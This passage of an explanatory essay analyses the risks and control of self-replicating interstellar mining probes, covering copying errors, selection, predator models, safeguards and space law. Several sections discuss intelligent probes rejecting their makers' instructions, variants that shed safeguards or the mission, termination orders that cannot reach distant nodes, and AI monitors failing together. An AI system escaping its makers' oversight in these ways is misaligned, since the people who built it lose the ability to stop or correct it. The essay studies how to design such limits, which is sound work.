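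Wiley is much less worried about runaway probes. He thinks that people who fear them imagine a reckless civilization adding self-copying to spacecraft not much better than ours. A really advanced civilization, he argues, would send probes at least as intelligent as people, and these would notice if one of their offspring was dangerously abnormal. In his view, if we can't imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans turning into a cancer as they explore the galaxy, we shouldn't expect it of probes either.

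An intelligent parent probe might well spot a defective copy, but it is less likely to notice a mistake that it shares. The comparison with people isn't very reassuring about control either, because settlers who live far from home for generations often end up governing themselves, however wise they are. If probes can reject bad instructions, their makers can't be sure they will follow good ones.

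Kowald imagines almost the opposite, a machine that never changes its mind or questions its mission. Makers who wanted obedience would prefer it, but it would also carry out mistaken orders. Nobody has shown how to build a probe that departs from its instructions only when its makers would want it to.

### Errors in copying the plans

Even if the original rules are right, copying errors may change them. Suppose the plans for a probe take up 10¹² bits, or about 125 gigabytes, and the copier makes one error for every 10¹⁵ bits it copies. About one copy in a thousand will contain a new error. Over 10,000 successive copies, enough to cross the galaxy, a line of probes will accumulate about ten errors if nothing checks for them.

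Ellery and Eiben call that error rate desirable, but they describe one error per billion bits as routine for space systems and one per million as typical of spacecraft communications. The result depends heavily on which rate applies.

| One error in every | New errors in each copy | Changes after 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ bits (typical spacecraft communications) | 1 million | 10 billion |
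| 10⁹ bits (routine in space systems) | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 10¹⁵ bits (target) | 0.001 | 10 |

Ten changes in a trillion bits are probably harmless in any one line of probes. But a fleet that builds a probe for every star in the galaxy makes 400 billion copies, so even at the target rate about 400 million of them contain a new error. Most of these errors would do nothing or stop the machine from working. But if changing any one of 2,500 bits in the plans would remove a limit on copying, we should expect such a change about once across the fleet.

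Checking greatly reduces the risk. One simple method is to store the plans three times and take a majority vote on each bit. An error then gets through only if at least two of the three versions have the same bit wrong. If errors are independent and occur at the routine rate of one per billion bits, a line of 10,000 copies would gather about 0.03 changes. That is about 300 times fewer than if each machine stored a single version copied at the target rate.

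Error-correcting codes achieve similar protection with less memory. One form of the Hamming code adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can correct any single wrong bit among the seven. Designers can apply several codes on top of one another. Ellery and Eiben report that the resources needed rise linearly while the error rate falls exponentially, so each further tenfold reduction in errors takes roughly the same amount of extra resources.

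Wiley, following Tipler, suggests that a simple checksum might be enough to keep mutated probes from ever operating. A checksum is a number calculated from an entire file, and it almost always changes if the file does. A new probe could recalculate the checksum from its own plans and not start if the result was wrong.

Wiley also compares probes with the cells of the human body. Those cells divide about 10¹⁶ times in a lifetime, whereas filling the galaxy takes about 10¹¹ replications. If each replication were as safe as a cell division, the risk of a runaway anywhere in the galaxy would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer. He expects deliberate engineering to do better than evolution, which would reduce the risk further.

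The comparison leaves out some important differences. Most human cells can divide only about 50 times, so errors have far less time to build up in one line than over 10,000 generations of probes. A runaway probe can also send copies to the next star, whereas a cancer dies with the patient. And the calculation assumes that replicating a whole factory is no more error-prone than dividing a cell, but nobody knows whether that is true. His main point still seems right for the plans alone, because engineers already know how to copy information with very few errors, and a probe's makers would have good reason to use those methods.

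Ellery and Eiben think error correction may only slow evolution, because some mistakes must eventually get through if the population grows large enough.

### Faults that a checksum misses

A probe with perfect plans can still build a bad copy, because errors accumulate in the cutting, welding and weighing. Kowald stresses that an error catastrophe, a runaway decline in which poor machines build even poorer ones, can happen even if no bit changes in the probe's computers.

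In an illustrative model where each generation works 5 per cent less well than the last, the fleet slows long before copying stops. It covers its first 100 light-years in about 29,000 years, but the next 100 take another 114,000. Its final range is 225 light-years, which it would have covered in 45,000 years without the losses.

Kowald thinks makers would knowingly accept this decline. Long-lived animals on Earth survive one or two centuries, and he estimates that people who no longer aged would live about 1,000 years on average before an accident or disease killed them. At 0.01c, with 500 years of building at each stop, a fleet takes 40,000 years to get 200 light-years from home. Makers who want results in their own lifetimes would therefore choose the design that copies fastest.

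A factory that makes many copying errors replicates slowly because its machines work badly, but very strict quality control also slows replication. The fastest design lies somewhere between these extremes, and Kowald argues that its accuracy is too low to prevent an error catastrophe.

That last step is doubtful. He drew the curve from general reasoning, and the fastest factory might be accurate enough to continue indefinitely. Some bacteria copy themselves in about 20 minutes, and their lines have survived for billions of years, which suggests that speed and lasting accuracy can go together.

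Error-correcting codes need few resources, so Kowald's point about the resources needed to prevent errors matters mainly for the machinery, which Ellery would protect by calibration. Calibration works well for a lathe that cuts every shaft slightly too long. But it wouldn't reveal a trace of the wrong element that will make a batch of insulation brittle in a hundred years, unless the factory also had a test for that element.

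Sensors are especially important for control. A probe with a sound rule against mining any moon that has life on it will still mine such a moon if its life detector has failed and always gives a negative result. A checksum of the probe's plans will not reveal the fault, because the plans are intact.

Equipment can also change while idle. Marinko points out that the repair systems age along with everything else. Tin and zinc can slowly grow whiskers, thin metal filaments that connect parts of a circuit meant to be separate. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, considers disabling a rogue machine by cutting the links in its neural circuits, but warns that whiskers might grow across the gaps and reconnect them.

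The checking equipment can fail too. If the circuit that compares two checksums sticks in the "match" position, every later error gets through. Similarly, Ellery explains that damage to certain DNA repair genes raises a cell's mutation rate by a factor of 100 to 1,000 and can lead to cancer. The same increase would turn ten changes over 10,000 copies into 1,000 to 10,000 changes. If each probe uses its own checking equipment to inspect its offspring's, a faulty checker may also approve the next faulty checker.

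An error catastrophe would stop a fleet that its makers could no longer control. Before then, however, the receivers, sensors and safeguards would deteriorate along with the furnaces, and many generations of machines could still copy themselves without being able to follow orders reliably.

### Selection for copying

Random faults become more dangerous if some of them spread. Natural selection can act on machines that aren't alive and don't want anything, provided that the machines differ from one another, their copies inherit the differences, and the differences affect how many successful copies each machine makes.

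Copying alone isn't enough for selection. Ellery and Eiben mention experiments with Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves. A program in Avida can't evolve if every possible mutation stops it from copying itself. The makers of a probe might try to design its plans the same way, so that any change to them would stop the probe from copying itself.

A probe's offspring can differ from it in useful ways without any copying error. Suppose a probe learns a quicker way to build a furnace and adds it to the plans for its offspring. A checksum wouldn't catch the change, because the parent would calculate a new one for the new plans. Fixing the weights and forbidding any change to the plans would prevent this, but it would also remove much of the adaptability a probe needs at an unfamiliar site.

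Variants that do less for their makers could copy themselves more successfully, because the mission uses up resources. A probe might have to survey each system, run a transmitter or stockpile metal that it isn't allowed to use. Suppose a probe that does this work averages 1.8 successful copies and a variant that skips it averages 2. If the variant starts as one probe in a million, it becomes as common as the original kind after about 130 generations, or a little over 140,000 years at 1,100 years per generation.

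This calculation applies only where free sites are plentiful. At the front of a large fleet, as in Hanson's model, arriving first matters more than making extra copies. If a variant cuts its build time from 1,000 years to 900 by neglecting the mission, its front moves at 0.01c instead of 0.0091c. After 11,000 years it is 10 light-years ahead, or one hop, and from then on it takes stars that the faithful probes would have reached next.

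Safeguards can be a burden in the same way, since many work by delaying or preventing copies. In Barlow's scheme, probes stop building if Earth withholds permission for 1,000 years. A probe with a broken version of this rule has no advantage while Earth keeps giving permission, but once the working probes stop, only the broken ones still make copies.

Selection might also weaken the natural limit that Kowald describes. If some lines in his model happened to lose only 4 per cent of their performance per generation and passed on this greater accuracy, they would last for about 57 generations instead of 45 and travel 285 light-years from home instead of 225. The outermost sites would all belong to the more accurate copiers, and any further improvement would extend their range.

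There is very little direct evidence about how much a mission would slow copying. The closest experiment seems to be one that Ellery cites, in which researchers trained a neural network to output its own weights. Giving the network another task made it worse at copying itself, but the network did not have to build the computer it ran on. The conflict between copying and other work could be much smaller for a mining probe, since the machinery that serves its makers might also help it build copies.

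How soon selection matters depends mostly on how much the probes vary. A fleet with well-protected plans and no learning might cross the galaxy before its probes varied enough for selection to have much effect. If the probes rewrite their own plans, selection could begin in the first few generations.

### Probes that feed on other probes

A variant could also gain by taking material from other probes. Since REPRO has to dig thousands of tonnes of rock for each tonne of machinery, another probe's factory would be a much richer source of material. In *Astrobiology*, a review of research on life in the universe, Chyba and Hand (2005) suggested that some mutated probes might become predators and keep the total number down, which would help explain why we haven't seen any probes.

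Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested the idea with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. Let N be the number of prey probes at a star and P the number of predators, both in thousands. Leaving out travel between stars, the equations are:

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K) − aNP

dP/dt = eNP − mP

The growth rate of the prey is b, K is the largest number of prey the star can support, and a measures how quickly predators destroy them. For the predators, e measures how quickly they multiply by eating prey, and m is the rate at which they fail. In these equations, predators cannot build copies from rock, so they die out if the prey do.

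Forgan applied the equations to 500 simulated stars, 23,000 to 33,000 light-years from the centre of the galaxy. A network with no loops and the shortest possible total length connected the stars. Prey and predator probes travelled along its links, at lower rates over longer distances. Each run started with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators, all at one star.

In the basic run, the predator and prey populations rose and fell before settling down. Nearly stopping the flow between stars delayed this by 200 to 400 million years but led to almost the same totals. The populations kept oscillating when the prey's growth rate varied from star to star. They also oscillated, but without a clear rhythm, when the number of prey a star could support varied. Large numbers of prey survived in every case, so Forgan concluded that predators don't reduce the population enough to explain why we see no probes.

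This conclusion about the empty sky is right, but predators still do great damage. With the basic settings, the equations for a single star balance at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators. Without predators, the star would support 20,000 prey, so predation cuts the prey population by about 95 per cent. That loss would be disastrous for a mining company, even though enough prey survive for us to expect some nearby.

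The timescales are only illustrative. Forgan's prey take more than a million years to double when undisturbed, which is very slow compared with REPRO. If every rate were a thousand times faster, the cycles at each star would last about 9,000 years instead of nine million. In the model, the stars also stay still, the raw material never runs out, and predators don't eat one another. Forgan expects that more prey would survive if predators did eat one another.

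Predators would also have trouble catching the front. Wiley points out that one probe can hardly chase another between stars at a tenth of the speed of light, so attacks would happen where probes stop to build. Because predators also have to stop and build, they don't gain on their prey. A predator that appeared on one side of the expanding region might cut off the territory beyond it, but the fleet would continue in other directions. Predators would have to arise independently on every side to enclose the fleet.

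Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, objected to the assumption that predators can live only on prey. A fox can't eat grass, but a mutated probe would probably still be able to mine asteroids. They added this second source of material to the equations for the predators:

dP/dt = eNP + gP

Here g is the rate at which predators multiply from raw material, minus their losses. If g is positive, predators increase even when there is nothing to hunt. Eventually there are enough of them to destroy prey faster than the prey can reproduce, and the prey never recover. In the example that Chen and colleagues plotted, the original probes quickly die out and the mutants grow exponentially. The outcome is the same whether mutations keep occurring or happen only once.

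The model leaves out the distances between stars and gives the original probes no way to defend themselves, so it probably overstates how quickly and certainly they would die out. But its account of what the machines consume seems more realistic than Forgan's. It also shows that a fleet's size is a poor guide to whether its makers still control it, because the total could keep rising while machines that no longer followed the mission replaced all the original ones.

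Chen and colleagues advise against designing probes to stop gathering material once they have mutated too far to recognize the original probes as their own kind. Linking gathering to recognition makes it more likely that one mutation will disrupt both. The result could be a predator that eats only the original probes, and the total number of probes would then rise and fall in cycles instead of growing. They count this as a failure because they assume that the makers want as many probes as possible. Makers who were more afraid of runaway growth might prefer this outcome, though they would lose many of their own probes.

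## Ways to keep replication limited

A limit on copying works if it keeps R, the average number of successful copies per machine, below 1, or if it stops all copying at a set point, however high R was before. Engineers have proposed several such limits. Each has drawbacks for the mission, and none has been tested on a von Neumann probe because nobody has built one yet.

### A cap on generations

In his 2022 paper on curbing replication, Ellery borrows a limit from human cells. Telomeres, which are stretches of repeated DNA, protect the ends of a cell's chromosomes. They lose 50 to 200 DNA letters each time the cell divides, and after about 50 divisions they are too short for the cell to divide again. This ceiling is known as the Hayflick limit.

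Ellery's machine stores its instructions in magnetic cores, the small rings, each holding one bit, that computers used until the 1970s. He adds a tail of blank cores. Before each round of copying, the machine removes one core from its own tail. It then assembles a blank memory with an equally short tail for the copy and transfers the instructions. Parent and copy have the same number of rounds left, and both stop copying when their tails are gone, so an old machine can't keep starting new lines of descendants. Ellery prefers this to lowering a number in software, which seems sensible because a single bit error could raise the number again without any core being replaced.

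If every machine makes two copies per round, the population triples each round. Thirteen rounds give 3¹³, or about 1.6 million machines, and 24 rounds give 282 billion. Ellery's figure of 424 billion seems to add up every round's population, which counts older machines repeatedly. A 25th round would give more than enough machines for every star in the galaxy, so a tail for the whole galaxy needs only 12 more rings than a tail for a modest region.

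R stays well above 1 until the tail runs out and then drops to zero, so the cap hardly slows the fleet before that point. But the makers have to choose the tail's length before they know how many copies will fail. If half the copies failed, a 13-ring tail would produce about 8,000 machines instead of 1.6 million. If the makers chose 21 rings to compensate and no copies failed, they would get ten billion.

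Ellery identifies a weak point in designs that make more than one copy per round. A machine that makes one copy needs only the tail as a counter, but one that makes two with tails of equal length needs another counter, such as a toggle switch, to end the round. If the switch sticks, the machine keeps making copies without shortening its tail, which Ellery compares to cancer. The tail would still limit the number of generations, but not the size of each one. A factory like REPRO, Freitas's 1980 design, could launch nine probes if it lasted 5,000 years. If the plans contained the fault and every machine made nine copies, the 13th generation would have 2.5 trillion machines.

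As a backup, Ellery suggests storing a computer virus in the machine's memory. If the machine started a third copy in one round, the virus would rewrite the machine's neural networks so that they could do little except output their own weights. But this safeguard also depends on counting the copies correctly.

A deeper problem is that a machine able to build all its own parts can also build memory rings, so nothing physical prevents it from growing a new tail. Human cells have the same weakness, because they carry the gene for telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. Healthy body cells mostly keep the gene switched off, but telomerase is active in 85 to 90 per cent of tumours.

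Magnetic cores are also bulky. Ellery gives a density of 2.5 million bits per cubic metre for the most compact version. At that density, plans of 10¹² bits would fill 400,000 cubic metres, a cube about 74 metres wide. A real probe would probably need denser memory for its plans and could use magnetic cores only for the counter.

### A part that only the makers can supply

Makers could design the probes so that each copy needs one imported part, and send a fixed stock of that part with the first probe. If the first probe carries 1,000 spare control chips and each copy needs one, there can be at most 1,001 machines, so R averaged over the whole line can't exceed 0.999, however well the probes work. At 100 grams each, the chips would weigh only 100 kg in total.

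Freitas and Merkle describe a similar safeguard in the Foresight Guidelines, a voluntary code for molecular machinery that they helped draft in 1999 and 2000. The code recommends making replicators depend on a single artificial fuel, or on artificial "vitamins" that no natural environment contains. Ellery rules out the related method of cutting off central supplies for controlling interstellar probes. A stock carried on board avoids his objection because it runs out without anyone having to cut it off.

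The probes have to divide the stock of chips among their copies, and a crash destroys any chips the lost probe was carrying. If the first probe gave half its chips to its first copy and that copy failed, the fleet could never reach more than about half its planned size. But chips salvaged from dead machines can go into new ones, so the stock limits how many machines work at once, not how many are ever built, and the probes could keep replacing themselves for as long as the chips last.

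Withholding a part that probes need to replicate fails completely as a safeguard if a factory becomes able to make the part. Choosing a part that doesn't occur in nature offers little protection, because the factory is built to refine dozens of elements and shape them into almost anything else. A hard-to-make chip is a better choice, but a probe with a capable AI system and several centuries to work might be able to make one.

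### Quotas and expiry dates

A quota limits how much machinery a site may hold. The closest published design is in *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (von Tiesenhausen, 1982), a NASA memorandum about fields of identical factories on the surface of a planet or moon. Each factory runs itself, but a control layer above them tracks their number, regulates growth, and stops it when the field reaches its planned capacity. It also reprograms any factory that contains copying errors.

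Such a quota could stop a fleet from using up a whole moon, but it affects R between stars only if it also counts launches. A limit of one launch per site keeps R at or below 1, as in the basic version of REPRO. With two launches per site, R stays below 1 only if fewer than half the copies succeed, and no engineer would aim for that. A strict quota therefore turns a branching family into a single chain and gives up most of the benefit of copying.

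Quotas also need accurate counting. Two probes that land on different moons of the same planet might each use the full allowance without detecting the other. In von Tiesenhausen's scheme, each factory's basic task is to keep itself working, which normally takes priority over everything else. The order to stop growing comes from the layer above. If that layer broke down, each factory would still have a rule to keep itself working but might have no rule to stop copying.

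The Foresight Guidelines also suggest programming termination dates into devices. The makers of a fleet could put the same calendar date into every copy. If probes had to stop 10,000 years after the first launch, a front moving at 0.009*c* would have travelled 90 light-years, through a region with about 11,000 stars. Even if the probes could build copies instantly, they couldn't get beyond 1,000 light-years at a cruising speed of 0.1*c*. No other limit described here restricts distance so firmly. However, each copy would set its clock by its parent's, so a stopped clock could exempt a machine and all its descendants.

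### Instructions from outside

A machine can be copied without containing its own description. Freitas and Merkle point out that it can work from instructions sent one at a time from outside, even if it has no computer or memory. In what they call the broadcast architecture, one central computer directs a large number of simple constructors, and only the constructors replicate. They regard this as inherently safe because a constructor that loses the signal can't do anything. It also lets the makers switch all the constructors to a new product at once. They acknowledge that local control is more robust and adapts better. With broadcast control, every constructor stops if the central computer fails.

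People on Earth could direct constructors on the Moon this way, but at another star, instructions for freeing a jammed drill would arrive years too late, because they depend on what the drill has just hit. The amount of data would be manageable, since sending 10¹² bits over 500 years takes only about 63 bits a second.

The central computer could travel with the constructors and direct them on site. If each new star needed another computer from home, the computer would have the same advantages and weaknesses as any other imported part. If the factory could build computers itself, it would be fully independent again, and broadcasting would no longer make it safe.

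A compromise would be to let the factory run itself but leave something essential, such as the design of the starship's engine, out of its plans. The makers would radio the missing design to a factory once they had reviewed its work. Until then, the factory's R would be zero. A REPRO factory takes 1,000 years to launch its first probe, so one within 500 light-years could send a request on landing and receive the reply before it was ready to launch. Withholding the design is a stronger safeguard than requiring permission, as Barlow's scheme does, because a probe could keep copying itself if the permission rule failed but would have to invent a missing design. The makers could probably withhold the design only once, though, because a factory that can store it can also pass it to its copies.

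### Factories that build no probes

Makers who want metal from a few nearby systems can choose a factory fleet, whose sites can't launch probes, so its R between stars is zero. Freitas and Merkle argue that limited-purpose replicators would be easier to build and safer than universal ones. They mention gene therapy, which uses viruses that can't replicate, as a precedent. They also suggest keeping copying inside a controlled factory and releasing only products that can't copy themselves. In a mining system, those products might be solar collectors or habitats.

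How much the makers lose by limiting replication depends on how many systems they want to reach. They lose little if they want a hundred, since they can launch a hundred seeds from home, but if they want a million they lose nearly all the advantage of replication.

Copying could still run out of control at one of these sites and use up a planetary system, but the damage would stay there unless the factory gained the ability to build a starship. A small error is unlikely to produce that ability, since building a ship like REPRO's is a bigger job than building the factory itself. A slower escape is conceivable, because vehicles that move ore between planets might also be able to throw a seed out of the system at about Voyager's speed. The seed would then have to start up and work after some 80,000 years in space.

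### Probes that police other probes

Police probes would destroy faulty factories from outside, unlike the other limits, which operate inside the machine that may go wrong. To bring the faulty line's R below 1, the probes would have to destroy more than 1 − 1/R of its factories before those factories launch any copies.

| R without police | Share of factories the police must destroy |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% |
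| 1.8 | 44% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 9 | 89% |

The faster a factory can build and launch a copy, the closer the police must be to stop it. News of a faulty factory D light-years away takes D years to arrive, and police travelling at 0.1*c* need another 10D years to get there. If the factory takes 1,000 years to launch its first copy, police within about 90 light-years can reach it in time. If it takes ten years, the police must already be in the same system. Guarding against fast replicators would therefore require a police fleet about as widespread as the replicators.

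Police probes that got their material from the machines they destroyed would cut the number of faulty probes without eliminating them, like Forgan's predators. Police that mined their own material could do better, but they would be another replicating fleet that needed limits. They would also need a reliable way to recognize a faulty probe. Police with the same plans as the faulty probe might have the same errors, while police with different plans might mistake an improved probe for a faulty one.

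Ellery concludes that safety requires several layers of protection. If two independent safeguards each failed in one machine in a million, both would fail in one machine in a trillion. A fleet with a probe at each of the galaxy's 400 billion stars would then probably contain no machine without a working limit. But safeguards that the same factory builds from the same plans are unlikely to fail independently, so the real benefit would be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

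### Can the makers end every node?

Ivliev says his fleet's growth is bounded, partly because the makers keep "termination authority on each node". His estimates cover the probes' mass, energy and travel time, but not how a termination order would reach them.

Distance is not much of a problem for the first 10,000 probes Barlow would send, which are all within 100 light-years, but it is a serious one for the million to a billion nodes he expects later. By his star count, with one node per star, a million nodes would occupy a region about 400 light-years in radius. A billion would have to spread out along the galaxy's fairly thin disc, to about 9,000 light-years from home. An order from home would take 9,000 years to reach a node at the edge. If that node and its descendants copied themselves every 1,100 years and had free sites nearby, they could produce eight more generations before the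 order arrived. With two copies per machine, the eighth generation would contain 256 machines.

The long sleeps that keep Ivliev's fleet quiet are another obstacle. A node that wakes for one year in every hundred will probably miss an order unless the makers repeat it for a century. And if nodes seldom report home, the makers may not know which ones exist.

Elsewhere in the paper, Ivliev lists local audits and termination conditions among the features of controlled replication. These seem much more promising because they don't have to wait for a signal, but they leave the machines on site to decide whether to terminate a node. A cap on generations could limit the fleet's growth if those machines kept to it. The makers' authority would be mostly nominal beyond the nearest few thousand nodes.

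Ivliev responds to people who consider self-replicating probes too dangerous by arguing that a civilization could forbid open-ended copying and still allow bounded copying. A careful civilization should apply this rule to its own fleet, but the rule would not limit probes built by others.

### When one party's restraint is not enough

If 999 parties limit their probes and one doesn't, the unlimited fleet can take the sites that the others left. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, makes a broader argument about settled galaxies. Stone, a PhD student, also considers dangers from speculative physics, such as a collapse of empty space into a more stable state. Applied to replicators, his argument runs as follows:

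1. Someone could build a self-replicating machine able to destroy a civilization that spans the galaxy.
2. A settled galaxy would contain a great many star systems, too far apart to act as one.
3. Each system would have some small chance of releasing such a machine, by accident or on purpose.
4. One release would be enough, because no defence would hold.
5. Over enough systems and enough time, a release is therefore almost certain.

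In symbols, if each of N systems has an independent chance p of a release in a given period, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

For the fourth step, Stone relies partly on the novelist Charlie Stross, who imagined a single malicious civilization sending out one probe that copies itself and builds lasers to destroy any planet with signs of technology.

The philosopher Toby Ord worked out an example in the comments on Stone's post, using numbers he stresses are arbitrary. In it, each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying its own civilization, and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Survivors can resettle planets that fail, so local disasters end civilization only if they strike every planet in the same century.

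| Settled planets | Chance that all fail separately | Chance that one destroys all | Total per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 in a million | about 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2 in a million | about 1% |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 6 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | practically zero | 63% | 63% |

Spreading out makes civilization much safer at first, but later increases the risk. With 100 billion settled systems, keeping the total risk to 1 per cent a century would require a risk of no more than one in ten trillion per system.

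The result in the bottom row depends heavily on the systems' risks being independent. Suppose a million systems run the same control software, and a destructive replicator can escape only through a fault they all share. Either they all release one or none does, so the chance of a disaster is one in a million instead of 63 per cent. One commenter, OscarD, suggested linking the systems' risks for this reason, but thought that making them so alike might take away a good deal of freedom and diversity.

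Another commenter, Michael St. Jules, objected that the chances also depend on how vulnerable the world is, which is unknown but the same for every system. If there is a 50 per cent chance that no replicator could ever destroy a galactic civilization, the total risk can't exceed 50 per cent, however many systems there are. Each safe century would also be some evidence that the danger was lower than people feared. Stone estimates that self-replicating machines are certainly possible and have a 75 per cent chance of being able to end such a civilization. By his figures, the risk from replicators levels off at 75 per cent, which is still very high. Stone replied that a civilization would need to be completely safe, and that it could hardly tell complete safety from a very small risk.

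The argument also depends on defences being weak. If established systems defeat 99 per cent of releases before they spread, the 63 per cent in Ord's example falls to about 1 per cent. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought it more likely than not that defenders have the advantage. He noted that Stross's probe kills civilizations before they become advanced, whereas an advanced civilization could watch for replicators and destroy their weapons early. Stone thinks attackers will eventually win, because a probe could study a defence and redesign itself to beat it, but he says this is a minority view among the people he has talked to.

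For replicators, Finnveden seems to have the better case. Nobody could stop a collapse of empty space from spreading, but a replicator has to overcome the defences of one system after another. If each hostile factory launched nine copies and fewer than one in nine succeeded, R would be below 1 and the outbreak would die out. An unlimited fleet is therefore most dangerous in an empty galaxy, where nobody can resist it.

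A commenter called Buck thought people would find some way to enforce the law, for example by sending AI monitors with the settlers to stop them from breaking it. Finnveden agreed that a solution was likely. He expects very capable AI long before interstellar settlement, which would leave plenty of time to prepare, provided that people can make the AI do what they want. Monitors would reduce the chance of a release in each star system, but they would also be copied machines far from home, as exposed to copying errors as the probes they watched. If all the monitors shared a flaw, every star system could lose its protection at once.

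Stone worries that someone will launch before a good system of control exists, and he wants interstellar travel banned until one does. He says such a system would need knowledge and powers like those of a god. He accepts that the first launch might not be the point of no return, since faster ships could catch up with an early, slow one.

Jelle Donders suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light could outrun any threat, because they would separate at almost 2*c* and nothing could reach them all. Dan Keys pointed out that speeds don't add that way. Two probes leaving the same place in opposite directions at 0.7*c* move apart at only about 0.94*c* as measured from either one, so a signal or a threat moving at the speed of light can still pass between them. The expansion of the universe would separate them only after billions of years. Donders accepted the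 correction and concluded that a threat moving at the speed of light would leave at most a thin shell of survivors moving outward around a dead region.

A mining fleet would spread too slowly to stay ahead of hostile replicators, though a faster front might, because replicators travel slower than light. If a hostile fleet spreading at 0.05*c* started from the same place 1,000 years after a mining front moving at 0.009*c*, it would catch up about 220 years after setting out. Even a front that escaped could not help the systems behind it.

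Ord's own suggestion, the most relevant to mining, is to make nearly all settlements incapable of causing a galaxy-wide disaster, for example by using some only for robots that collect energy. In the formula, N would then count only the systems that could release a replicator. A galaxy with a billion simple mines and six governed worlds might be about as safe as the six worlds alone, as long as nobody could convert the mines to release replicators.

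Stone later explained that "probably" in his title meant a chance of just over 50 per cent. That still looks too high for replicators alone, because it depends on defences being weak and systems failing independently. But he is right that one careless party can cause disaster however careful the others are, unless they can stop it.

### What space law covers

The main law on activities in space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 states have joined. It doesn't mention replication, but several of its articles would apply to the first probe and perhaps to its copies.

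Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. Lawyers disagree about how far this restricts mining. Since 2015 US law has recognized a company's ownership of the material it extracts, and the states that signed the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles from 2020, hold that extraction isn't in itself appropriation. That view is harder to defend for a fleet that dismantles a whole moon or occupies every good site in a system, since little would be left for anyone else.

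Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states are responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, and must authorize and continually supervise them. This responsibility doesn't depend on who built the machine, so the state that approved the original would probably be responsible for its copies too. Continual supervision would be hard when a report and a response can each take a century, and a regulator could reasonably refuse to license a probe for that reason. A company might argue that a built-in limit on the number of generations is a form of supervision, but no court has ruled on such a claim.

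Article VII makes a state liable if an object it launches, or a part of that object, damages another member state or its people. A 1972 convention requires proof of fault when the damage happens in space. A copy built from asteroid metal never left the Earth and may contain nothing that did, so the makers of the original probe could argue that no state launched the copy. The better argument seems to be that whoever launched the parent also procured the launch of its descendants, since the treaty covers states that procure a launch as well as those that carry one out. Article VIII gives this some support, because its ownership rule covers objects constructed on a celestial body. After twenty generations, though, it might be impossible to prove which state's probe caused the damage and that the state was at fault. Article VII also gives no claim to an independent colony that never joined the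 treaty.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid harmful contamination of celestial bodies. It also requires them to consult other members before any activity they have reason to think could harmfully interfere with those members' work in space. Space agencies apply the contamination rule mainly to microbes. A spreading population of machines might count as contamination in the ordinary sense of the word, but that reading is untested. The duty to consult may be more useful because it applies before launch, when the parties are still close enough to stop one another. However, any state can leave the treaty a year after giving notice.

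One principle in the Foresight Guidelines is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. No von Neumann probe could comply, because copying itself in such an environment is how it works. But the guidelines are voluntary and were written for molecular machines. Freitas and Merkle recount that in 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill calling for a study of possible safety standards for technologies including self-replicating nanoscale machines. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

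The European Union's AI Act mentions models that copy themselves as a possible risk, and its obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. That risk concerns software rather than mining machines. There is no well-known rule from 2025 or 2026 on physical self-replication in space, though a national regulator could have put one in a licence without attracting much notice.
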